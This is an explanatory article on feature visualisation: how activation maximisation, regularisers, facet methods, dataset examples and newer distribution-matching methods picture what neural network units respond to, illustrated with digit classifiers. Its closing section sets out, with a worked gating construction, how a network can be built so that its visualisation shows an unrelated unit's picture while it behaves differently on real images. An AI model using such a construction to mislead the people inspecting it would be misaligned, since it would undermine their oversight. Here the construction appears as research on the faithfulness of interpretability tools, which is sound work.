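# Feature visualisation as a tool for understanding how neural networks generalise over training

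## What a picture of a unit can say about generalisation

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for showing, as an image, what one part of an artificial neural network responds to. A network that reads handwriting or sorts photographs computes hundreds or even millions of intermediate numbers, which take on their roles during training without a programmer deciding what they should stand for. Feature visualisation produces an image that makes one of these numbers large, and a person can then guess the number's role from the image. Researchers who repeat this at several points in training can watch the roles form. The resulting series of images may also bear on the harder question of why a trained network works on inputs that were not in its training data.

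### A small network that reads digits

*Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (2019), a paper on plotting how a network's insides change, includes a small network that is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It has three layers of 64 units each, and it learned to identify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey levels, so the network's input is a list of 784 numbers.

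A unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers before it. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each of the 784 grey levels by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero. Units in the second layer do the same with the 64 activations of the first, and so on up to ten output units, one for each digit. The network has about 59,000 weights and biases in all, and only their values distinguish it from an untrained network of the same shape.

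The raw score of an output unit is its logit. A formula called the softmax turns the ten logits $a_0, \dots, a_9$ into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_{n=0}^{9} e^{a_n}}$$

If the logit for 4 is 5, the logit for 9 is 3 and the other eight are far lower, the image gets about an 88% probability of being a 4.

A feature is the property of the input that a unit responds to, such as a slanting stroke or a closed loop. Some features may not correspond to any single unit. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show a unit in a photograph classifier that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, and they take such cases as a sign that single units are not necessarily the right parts to study. Researchers therefore also visualise directions, which are weighted combinations of the activations in a layer. A convolutional network applies each of its small filters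 of weights at every position in the image, and researchers often visualise a channel, which is one filter's responses at all positions.

Training sets the weights, which begin at random values. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and calculus gives the gradient, which is how fast the average loss $C$ would rise if a given weight grew. Gradient descent moves each weight a little the other way. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, write the update as

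$$w_{j+1} = w_j - \eta \, \frac{\partial C}{\partial w}$$

where $j$ counts the updates and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each update usually draws on a small batch of images. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and a copy of the weights saved at some moment is a checkpoint. The small digit reader trained for 300 epochs and reached 96% accuracy on images held out of training. Its units changed most in the early epochs and by smaller and smaller steps later, which is a good reason to save checkpoints densely at the start. Pictures of the same unit at successive checkpoints make up a visualisation series.

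### Writers the network has never met

MNIST suits the study of generalisation because every test digit was written by someone whose handwriting the network did not see in training. According to *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges drew half the digits from US Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students, put 60,000 images in the training set and 10,000 in the public test set, and made sure that no writer appeared in both. They put the number of training writers at about 250, but a later count, in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), is 539. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the digits to their writers and attributed the public test set to 250 students and 48 Census employees.

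Generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training set. Memorisation is fitting particular training examples by details peculiar to them, such as a speck of ink beside one student's 7. The usual sign of memorisation is a gap between training and test accuracy. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a network on a tenth of ImageNet, which contains about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The network correctly classified all of its training photographs but only 20.2% of the held-out ones. A network can also both memorise and generalise, for example by applying a general rule to most digits and memorising a few exceptions.

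A third term, invariance, describes a response that stays the same, or nearly the same, when the input changes in a given way. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define it strictly. The network up to layer $i$, written $F_i$, is invariant to a change $\Delta x$ in the image $x$ when $F_i(x + \Delta x) = F_i(x)$. Whether invariance is useful depends on the change. A digit classifier should have some invariance to slant, but none to the small gap at the top that often distinguishes a 4 from a 9.

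MNIST test accuracy measures performance on new writers fairly well. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 test digits that the makers of MNIST had never distributed. A convolutional network that misclassified 0.82% of the public test set misclassified 1.08% of the reconstructed digits. That is only somewhat worse, even though hundreds of publications had reported results on the same 10,000 public images over a quarter of a century. But test accuracy doesn't show how the network gets its answers.

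### Two networks with the same accuracy

Two networks could both name 96% of the test digits correctly in different ways. One, the stroke network, has units that detect strokes, and it recognises a 4 by how the strokes meet. The other, the edge network, detects only where ink comes near the edge of the image.

The edge network has some basis in how the images were prepared. LeCun and colleagues scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, kept its proportions, and placed its centre of mass at the middle of the larger image. How near the ink comes to each side therefore depends on the digit's shape. An upright 1, for example, reaches far up and down but leaves wide margins on the left and right. This cue alone probably wouldn't get a real network to 96%, but the test images were prepared in the same way as the training images, so the cue will tend to give similar accuracy on both. The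 difference between the edge network and the stroke network would show only on other images, such as one with a smudge in the margin, which could easily change the edge network's answer but wouldn't change the stroke network's.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) built a real example of this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing once they controlled for location. A rule based on shape, location or even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have passed a test on images with the same arrangement. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule that passes such a test but fails on systematically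 different images.

Jacobsen and colleagues planted a cue in the MNIST digit images by adding a single pixel at the left border of each, at a height that gave away the digit. A ResNet, a standard convolutional network, made no errors when the pixel was present but misclassified 73.8% of images without it. Random guessing among ten digits would be wrong about 90% of the time, so the network had learned a little about the digits themselves.

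Both experiments rig the data to offer an easy way out, but models with similar accuracy can generalise differently without such rigging. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models from the same training procedure, with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary held-out data, generalised differently on tests designed for the application. Two methods can also have similar test errors when only one of them stores the training images. In the MNIST results listed by LeCun and colleagues, a network with one layer of 300 hidden units has a test error of 4.7%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which keeps the training images and labels a new digit by the stored ones that match it best pixel for pixel, has a test error of 5.0%.

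Testing on altered images can separate such rivals, but the tester first has to think of the right alteration, such as smudging the margins to expose the edge network. Looking inside the network is one way to find alterations worth testing.

### Selecting, synthesising and attributing

When a network has very few inputs, we can draw everything that a unit does. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks that take a pixel's position as input and output its colour, so each hidden unit's activation over all possible inputs is itself a picture. Two of these networks draw the same skull, but their hidden units look radically different. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from ordinary gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that the disorder they see in the gradient-trained network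 also harms generalisation in large models. A digit reader has 784 inputs with 256 possible grey levels each, which is too many combinations to draw, so anyone using feature visualisation has to choose which inputs to show.

One way to picture what a unit responds to is to run a dataset through the network and select the images that activate the unit most. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), show the top nine for each feature. These are real images, but they contain more than the unit responds to. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), give the example of a photograph of a bird on a branch that activates a unit. A researcher can't tell from the photograph whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch, and the dataset may not contain an image that would resolve the question.

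The other way is to synthesise the image by activation maximisation. The researcher starts from random pixels, keeps the weights frozen, and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation.

For both imagined networks, the images selected for the output unit of the digit 4 would be ordinary 4s, since both networks are right about most 4s, and a viewer would learn almost nothing from them. A synthesised image for the edge network, however, should have ink around the margin and nothing meaningful in the middle. Olah and colleagues make the general point that synthesis separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause in the data. But without some constraint, the synthesised image tends to fill with noise, and a single image may show only one facet of the unit, meaning one of several kinds of input that activate it.

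The older literature sometimes uses the name feature visualisation for attribution, which is a different tool. Attribution marks the parts of a given image that mattered to the network's response. For a particular 4 from the test set, an attribution map of the edge network would highlight pixels near the margin. That map applies only to that 4, whereas feature visualisation describes a unit independently of any particular input image.

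### From digits to photographs

Researchers were already displaying first-layer weights as images, which works because each first-layer unit has one weight per pixel. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) lists this as a very common debugging tool. For deeper layers, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They used 2.5 million distorted MNIST digits and small patches of natural images. The digit networks whose units they show were trained without labels, so these were hidden units rather than class scores. Some third-layer units still produced what they called pseudo-digits, and most of nine random starting images led to roughly the same picture. On natural patches 20 pixels wide instead of 12, the optimisation no longer settled on a single picture, and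 they doubted that the method would work on large images unless convolutional networks helped.

Within a few years, others applied the idea to networks trained on photographs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan et al., 2013) visualised the output units of convolutional image classifiers. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski et al., 2015) visualised units in every layer and added new constraints that made the images easier to recognise.

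### Two questions about training

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues made pictures from a photograph classifier every 10,000 updates during training, and the pictures went from blurry to clear as accuracy rose. But a clear picture is not enough to conclude that a network generalises. Their network with 20.2% accuracy on held-out photographs still produced recognisable pictures, though they were worse than those of a well-trained network.

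The other question is how a network learns to tolerate variation in slant, thickness, position and style. The preparation of MNIST removes some of this variation before training, most obviously in size and position, but what remains has a large effect on accuracy. LeCun and colleagues report that the test error of the 300-unit network falls from 4.7% to 1.6% when the digits are deskewed, or sheared so that each stands upright. Even small shifts in position matter. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error leaves MNIST digits on average half a pixel off centre, and that training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test set.

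A picture of the input that a unit responds to most is only indirect evidence of how the unit generalises, because it shows where the response peaks and not how quickly it falls as the digit leans. A Stanford web page, *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, pairs a unit's optimal image with a second visualisation that shows which changes the unit is invariant to. Zeiler and Fergus measured tolerance directly by shifting, scaling and rotating five photographs and recording how much the activations changed. Their network's output was stable under shifts and scaling but generally not under rotation. Neither method explains where the tolerance comes from, and candidate explanations range from stored templates to tolerance built into the network's design.

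## Making a picture of what a unit responds to

Activation maximisation turns the making of a picture into an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be an image, $a(x)$ the activation under study, and $R(x)$ a regulariser, here a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. The picture is the image with the best balance of the two:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

No formula gives $x^*$ for a deep network, so researchers approach it step by step. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues write each step as

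$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the size of the step. This is training with the roles of weights and pixels exchanged. The computer runs the image forward to get the activation, works back through the layers to find how the activation would respond to each pixel, nudges every pixel accordingly, and repeats.

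### Four pixels, solved exactly

The simplest unit is linear: $a(x) = w \cdot x$, the sum of each pixel times its weight. (A bias would add the same amount for every image, so it can't affect which image is best.) This sum has no maximum until something limits the image, because doubling the brightness of a good image doubles the activation. One possible limit is to fix the image's norm, $\|x\| = \sqrt{x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2}$, at some value $r$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w \cdot x$ can't exceed $r\|w\|$, and it reaches that value only at

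$$x^* = r\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

So the picture is the weights, rescaled to norm $r$. For example, if a unit has four input pixels and weights $w = (4, -2, 2, -1)$, the norm of $w$ is $\sqrt{16 + 4 + 4 + 1} = 5$. With $r = 1$, the best image is $(0.8, -0.4, 0.4, -0.2)$, and the unit's activation is 5.

A digit image can't contain negative ink, however. If every pixel has to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white, meaning full ink), the best choice is 1 wherever the weight is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. The picture becomes $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, with an activation of 6. It no longer shows the sizes of the weights, since the pixels with weights 4 and 2 are equally white and those with weights −2 and −1 are equally black. It also doesn't show that ink in the black pixels would lower the activation. A pixel with a weight of zero would keep its starting value.

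Gradient steps reach the same image. The gradient of a linear unit is $w$ everywhere, so one step of size 0.1 from a uniform grey of 0.5 gives $(0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.4)$ and raises the activation from 1.5 to 4. If the computer clips each pixel to the allowed range, the image reaches $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ after five steps.

Much of this carries over to deep networks. In a network whose units replace negative sums with zero, a unit's activation is a linear function of the pixels as long as the same hidden units stay switched on. The gradient at an image is the set of weights in that function. As the image changes, hidden units switch on and off, which changes the weights. The steps therefore climb to a peak that depends on the starting image and may not be the highest.

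### What to maximise

A researcher first chooses $a(x)$. In a convolutional network, it can be one filter's response at a single position or the sum of its responses over the whole channel. Using a single position gives one copy of the pattern, inside the patch of image that can affect that response. Using the channel tends to give many copies scattered over the image, so it can't show whether position matters. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* use the channel objective. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and process the patches together. For these models, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) treats the same entry in each patch's list of activations as the equivalent of a channel and combines its values over all patches.

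The simplest objective for a direction $v$ in a layer with activations $f(x)$ is $f(x) \cdot v$, but this can rise just because the whole layer becomes more active. *Probing the Probes* (2025) divides by the length of the activation vector and maximises $f(x) \cdot v / \|f(x)\|$, which rises only if $f(x)$ points more nearly in the direction of $v$. Many recent papers take their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Random directions can also give interpretable pictures, though *Feature Visualization* found that they do so less often than single neurons.

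For an output unit, we can maximise either the logit or the probability. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising logits gives better-looking images. One of two explanations is that the softmax depends only on differences between logits. In the earlier example, where the logits for 4 and 9 were 5 and 3, raising the logit for 4 to 6 increases the probability of a 4 from 88% to 95%, but so does lowering the logit for 9 to 2. Maximising the probability can therefore remove whatever looks like a 9 without making the image look more like a 4.

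The other explanation concerns the gradient. For class $i$ it is

$$\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial x} = P_i \left( \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j P_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x} \right)$$

If the starting noise gets a probability of 0.001, the factor in front of the bracket makes the step a thousandth of its normal size. The bracket shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1. Maximising $\log P_i$ removes the factor but keeps the bracket, and Nguyen and colleagues report that this works well.

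They also point out that an image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike, so the picture may not show what is particular to either. Similarly, an image that maximises the logit for 4 should include much that a 4 shares with a 9. Someone who wants to know whether the network uses the gap at the top of the 4 would do better to maximise $\log P_4$, or the logit for 4 minus the logit for 9.

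### Where to start and when to stop

The choice of random starting image often matters little, as Erhan and colleagues found with digits. Starting from a photograph is riskier, because the network's activations can be so sensitive that a barely visible change to a picture of a school bus makes the network label it "ostrich". The altered picture still looks like a school bus. It is an adversarial example, an image changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it.

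Researchers choose the step size by trial. For the four-pixel unit, a step size of 1 would reach the silhouette at once, but in a deep network a large step moves the image outside the region where the gradient was valid. Researchers stop when the activation passes a threshold or after a fixed number of steps. Zhu and Cangelosi use 1,000 steps throughout. *Feature Visualization* uses 2,560 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step for each parameter, and notes that the objective kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially. So these pictures are not true maxima, and the number of steps partly determines what they look like.

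### Why the raw picture looks like noise

The noise in an unregularised picture strongly activates the unit. It is high-frequency, meaning that brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next.

Part of the reason is that many tiny changes can add more to a unit's activation than one visible shape. Suppose a linear unit has 784 weights, each 0.05 in size, with signs that vary irregularly over the image. Moving every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign adds $784 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 \approx 3.9$ to the activation. A full white stroke of 60 pixels, all with positive weights, adds only 3.0. The tiny changes look like noise because they follow the irregular signs of the weights.

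The network's design contributes too. Convolutional networks often skip positions between layers or pool neighbouring responses, and *Feature Visualization* shows that both operations leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Natural images also contain little fine-grained contrast, so training does little to discourage strong responses to it.

A fully connected digit reader has one more source of speckle. The update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the grey level of its pixel. If black is coded as zero, the weights of a pixel that is black in every training image keep their random initial values, unless training also shrinks all weights. Activation maximisation still puts ink on those pixels. They lie at the margin, where the edge network imagined earlier would produce meaningful ink, so a researcher looking for that shortcut should hold them at black.

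### What each remedy hides or adds

Every remedy builds in an assumption about what images should look like. Nguyen and colleagues make this explicit by treating $-R(x)$ as the logarithm of a probability, so the penalty is low for images the researcher considers likely. Features that come from this assumption will appear in the picture whether or not the unit responds to them.

**Norm penalties** push pixels towards zero. For the linear unit, maximising $w \cdot x - \lambda\|x\|^2$ gives $x = w/2\lambda$, the same picture as fixing the norm. This stops extreme pixel values but does nothing about noisy weights. A penalty on the sum of absolute pixel values acts as a threshold. If the penalty is 3 per unit of pixel value and pixels lie between 0 and 1, the four-pixel picture changes from $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ to $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, because the third pixel's weight of 2 is less than the penalty. *Resolving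 superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses such a penalty to get dark backgrounds. The darkness comes at least partly from the penalty, so it doesn't show that the unit responds more strongly to an empty background.

**Total variation** penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. This removes speckle and favours flat patches with clean borders, but it can also add ink. Suppose the four pixels are in a row, and we subtract $\mu$ times the total difference between neighbours from the score. The silhouette $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ has three differences of 1, so it scores $6 - 3\mu$. The all-white image has none and scores 3. When $\mu$ exceeds 1, the all-white image scores higher, even though it has ink on two pixels that lower the unit's response.

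**Blurring** the image slightly after each step works in a similar way, but it softens real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter reduces this problem by smoothing within regions and leaving strong edges alone. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) compared several of these methods on a photograph classifier. Total variation alone gave fairly good pictures, and blurring did just as well when combined with random shifts and a gradually reduced radius. *SALVE* (2025) still uses the older norm and total-variation penalties, combined with random transformations, to picture sparse autoencoder features.

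**Random transformations** shift, scale or rotate the image a little before each step, so that only patterns that survive the change build up. A checkerboard of single pixels turns into its own negative when it moves one pixel sideways, so its contributions tend to cancel. For a linear unit, averaging the activation over random shifts of the image is exactly the same as averaging the weights over the opposite shifts. The picture therefore shows a blurred version of the weights, and a unit that is very sensitive to position will look like one that is not.

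*Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Shifts that large would push much of a digit out of a 28-pixel-wide image, so smaller images need smaller shifts. If the procedure included rotation, the picture is poor evidence that the unit itself tolerates rotation.

**Optimisation in Fourier space** treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and adjusts the coefficients of these waves instead of the pixels. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position), and the coefficients are scaled so that coarse waves grow faster. This technique, called preconditioning, changes the path the steps take but not which image is best. For a linear unit, optimisation from a blank image first produces a copy of the unit's weights with the fine detail turned down,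 and the fine detail reaches full strength only if the steps continue. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks. Either way, if the steps stop early, the picture for a unit that depends on fine texture will look smoother than it should.

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) found that this approach fails on deeper, newer networks. On a vision transformer, pictures made for all 1,000 ImageNet classes had, on average, far more energy at high frequencies than real photographs. The paper did not find this excess in older networks such as VGG or LeNet, an early digit-recognition network, so small digit networks may not need the stronger remedy.

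Fel and colleagues propose **MACO**, which fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over a set of natural images and optimises only the phases. This sets the amount of fine detail in advance, so noise can't build up. The method needs no penalty weight and only two kinds of random change, cropping and added noise. In late 2025, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* applied it to the summed activation of a group of neurons.

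For a linear unit, if we leave out the random changes and any limit on pixel values, the best picture under MACO combines the phases of the unit's weights with the magnitudes of the average photograph. It shows where the structure lies but not how strongly the unit responds to coarse or fine detail. Because the magnitudes are fixed, parts of the image that hardly affect the unit fill up with texture. To deal with this, Fel and colleagues add up the gradients over the whole run and make the areas that received little of them transparent. For digits, one would want to take the average from digits, since photographs have quite different spectra.

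These methods constrain local texture more than the layout of the whole image. A picture for "bell pepper" may contain several pieces of pepper and no complete one. Nguyen and colleagues discuss two explanations in their survey: the network may have learned only local parts, such as shiny green skin, or adding another piece may be easier for the optimisation than building one coherent object. For digits, the choice of explanation could determine whether a viewer concludes that the network stores a whole 4 or only its strokes. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* reduces the repetition by starting with a blurry central object and then updating the centre more than the edges, but this means the central object comes partly from the method itself.

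**Learned priors** constrain the picture most. The computer searches among the inputs of a generator, a network trained separately to turn a list of numbers (4,096 in one version) into a realistic image. The pictures look much more natural, but a viewer can't easily tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues found that their generator could also draw blurry and cut-up images, so it doesn't make everything look realistic. The pictures also vary little and resemble the nine real images that activate the unit most.

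*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies these methods to images of tissue. It warns that the pictures depend on the architecture, the layer and the optimisation settings, and that they aren't faithful reconstructions of how the network decides.

### Several facets of one unit

A single picture can mislead even if it is free of noise. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose single picture shows eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. A varied set of pictures for the same unit included some without eyes and one with upward curves, suggesting that the unit responds to fur texture instead. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

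To get such a set, the computer optimises several images together and adds a diversity term that rewards them for being different. For each image it computes a Gram matrix $G$, in which the entry $G_{ij}$ multiplies the responses of channels $i$ and $j$ at each position and sums over positions. The diversity term is then

$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a) \cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\|\,\|\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\|}$$

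where $a$ and $b$ run over the images and $\mathrm{vec}$ writes a matrix as one long list. The Gram matrix records which channels are active together but not where, so two copies of the same 4 in different places count as nearly identical. This pushes the images towards different features instead of different positions. It can also push too hard, and unrelated details such as eyes then appear just to make the images differ.

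Another way is to start from different images. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* takes the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class and records the activations each one produces in a late layer. It then reduces these activations to two dimensions and sorts the photographs into ten clusters. The average of the 15 photographs nearest a cluster's centre becomes the starting image for one facet. For "grocery store", this gave pictures of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of a shop. For a hidden unit, the clusters come from the 1,000 images that activate it most, out of 50,000 validation images.

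The facets of units in the first two layers looked alike. From the third layer on, they differed more and more, first in rotation, pose and colour, and later in the number and kind of objects. Some units in late hidden layers seemed to mix several things. One combined a turtle with a scuba diver, and its top images also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest it may represent "something underwater", but they couldn't rule out that their clusters were impure.

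Since the starting images come from the data, a facet might just be a copy of its start. In the experiments, the start influenced the final picture but didn't determine it. An average of two different photographs usually led to a picture of one facet or the other, in the same general style but with different details. However, a stuffed pepper turned into a whole pepper, and for one hidden unit a photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog. A researcher could use the same method to look for separate facets of the digit 7, with and without a crossbar, and should check whether a picture with a crossbar also emerges from a start without one.

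### Real examples, deconvolution and readable weights

Dataset examples avoid the problem of noise and show a unit's moderate responses as well as its strongest. However, they can be ambiguous. If the examples show a bird on a branch, the unit could be responding to either the bird or the branch. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found whole images uninformative for features in early layers, because such a feature may be active in a single patch. It therefore shows the patches instead.

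Cropping doesn't help when two properties occur in the same place. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show two sparse autoencoder features with nearly identical top images, where one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. To tell them apart, they raise or lower one feature in a real image's activations and decode the result back into an image. They test each kind of evidence by giving it to a language model and asking it to predict which of two new images would activate a feature more, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

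For bird photographs and a vision model called DINOv3, the score was 66.3% with the top examples alone, 73.0% after adding the images with the lowest activations, and 74.8% after also adding the decoded images. On ImageNet, whose classes are much coarser, adding the decoded images to the other two sets lowered the score slightly, from 76.9% to 76.2%. Adding low-activation examples takes little compute, and it helped more than adding the decoded images.

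Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for convolutional networks, also begins with a real image. The network processes the image and records which position had the largest value in each pooling region. The method then sets every activation in the chosen layer to zero except the one under study, and passes that activation back through the earlier layers. At each stage it returns values to the recorded positions, removes negative ones and applies the filters in reverse. The result is a picture of the pattern in this image that contributed to the response. The method involves no optimisation that could go wrong, but the picture applies only to that image, as in attribution. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* also tried deconvolution on the units that seemed to mix several concepts, but the results didn't settle whether they really did.

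If the weights themselves were readable, none of this would be necessary. They are in the linear case, and one kind of nonlinear layer comes close. A bilinear layer replaces the usual unit with a product of two weighted sums, $(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x)$. If the output is a weighted sum of such products, each logit has the form

$$a(x) = x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (e_i \cdot x)^2$$

where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix that follows directly from the weights, and $e_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image, and in a network trained on handwriting the leading ones can look like digits. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue shows a pattern that raises the logit, and one with a negative eigenvalue shows a pattern that lowers it. With the norm fixed at $r$ and a positive largest eigenvalue, the exact solution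 to activation maximisation is $r$ times the eigenvector with that eigenvalue, or its negative.

For example, suppose an image has four pixels and the logit is $(x_1 + x_2)(x_3 + x_4)$, which is high only if both halves of the image contain ink. Its eigenvectors are $\tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, 1, 1)$ with eigenvalue 1, $\tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, -1, -1)$ with eigenvalue −1, and two with eigenvalue 0. The first represents ink in both halves, and the second represents an imbalance between the halves, which lowers the logit. Activation maximisation would find only the first. However, the researcher has to build the network with quadratic layers from the start, and stacking several of them produces higher powers of the pixels, which one set of eigenvectors cannot fully describe.

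### Matching real images instead of maximising

Two recent methods optimise for something other than the highest activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts with a set of reference images, such as random training images of a class or the patches that activate a hidden unit most. It then optimises a picture so that its activations in a few layers have the same distribution as those of the references. This discourages repeated fragments, which would produce too many high values, unless real images contain them too.

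The comparison sorts each channel's responses in the synthetic picture and in a reference, then matches them from smallest to largest. If the responses at three positions are 1, 5 and 2 in the synthetic picture and 10, 4 and 6 in the reference, the targets are 4, 10 and 6. The loss is the average squared difference between the responses and their targets. The positions of the values in the reference don't affect it, which may be one reason the method still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements, a limitation Görgün and colleagues acknowledge. For hidden units, they also weight each activation by its relevance to the unit, so that grass behind an animal doesn't end up in the picture of an ear detector.

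The pictures were tested on five networks. One of these, a ResNet50, assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4% for MACO and 21.3% for Fourier optimisation. The last two scored low even though both methods maximise the class's logit, which fits the earlier point that a high logit for one class doesn't keep the others low. But a high score doesn't prove that a picture is good, because unreadable noise can achieve one too.

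A separate model, CLIP, which matches images to text, recognised 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, close to the 69.1% for real images and far above MACO's 12.9%. DeepInversion, an older method that also uses statistics from the network, reached 29.9%, but it beat VITAL on a measure of how close the pictures' statistics are to those of real images, on both networks where Görgün and colleagues ran it. In a study with 58 people, participants rated VITAL's pictures higher, and their own descriptions of these pictures came closer to the correct class.

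These tests mostly measure whether people and models can recognise the class. VITAL's objective uses real images of the class, which gives it an advantage on these tests. Early layers carry information that later layers do not use, so matching activations in early layers can bring back details typical of the class but irrelevant to the unit.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the explanation of a feature should be a whole distribution of images. They look for the distribution $q$ that stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while its average activation reaches a chosen level. The solution is

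$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}}{Z}$$

where $\beta$ depends on the chosen level and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose 90% of natural images give an activation of 0, 9% give 2 and 1% give 4. With $\beta = 1$ the shares become about 43%, 31% and 26%. Strongly activating images are now much more common, but moderate ones remain. As $\beta$ grows, the distribution narrows to the images with the highest activation. Zhou and colleagues object to that extreme because the single best image can be very unlike the images that normally activate the feature. They object to a fixed cut-off as well, since many of the images above it only just pass, and a small change in the cut-off can replace them.

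They draw images from $q$ with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise over many steps. At each step they estimate the finished image, compute the gradient of the feature's activation on that estimate, and push the image in that direction. They compared this method with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through text prompts. The comparison used 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, and they adjusted each method to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a common idea. The people's average ratings were 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer.

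It also scored best on two automatic measures of image quality, though it barely beat DiffExplainer on one of them (6.78 against 6.75). The main experiments don't compare it with VITAL. It is also slower and needs more memory than ordinary activation maximisation.

Zhou and colleagues concede that a prior based on natural images may favour natural-looking explanations and miss evidence that matters to the model but doesn't look natural. For the edge network, a diffusion model trained on digits would probably draw complete 4s, adding the strokes in the middle itself. A picture made with a weak regulariser would be harder to read but more likely to leave the middle without a digit, and so to expose the shortcut.

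## Checking that the picture is faithful to the unit

Whatever the regularisation, activation maximisation produces a picture that the network would never receive in normal use. Anyone who uses that picture to explain a unit assumes that the unit processes ordinary photographs or digits in the same way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023, later revised). They built networks that give deliberately misleading pictures, checked how an ordinary network processes its own pictures, and worked out what a picture can guarantee in principle.

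### Networks built to display the wrong picture

Suppose someone wants a unit A to behave like unit F on photographs but to yield the picture of an unrelated unit D. They add a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image that comes from activation maximisation. Two more units, B and C, then let through either D or F:

$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

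Here $k$ is a constant at least as large as any activation of D or F, and D and F are never negative. Suppose $D = 3$, $F = 7$ and $k = 100$. On a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 7, and A is 7, the same as F. On a synthetic image, E is 0, so B is 3, C is 0, and A is 3, the same as D. Running activation maximisation on A therefore maximises D.

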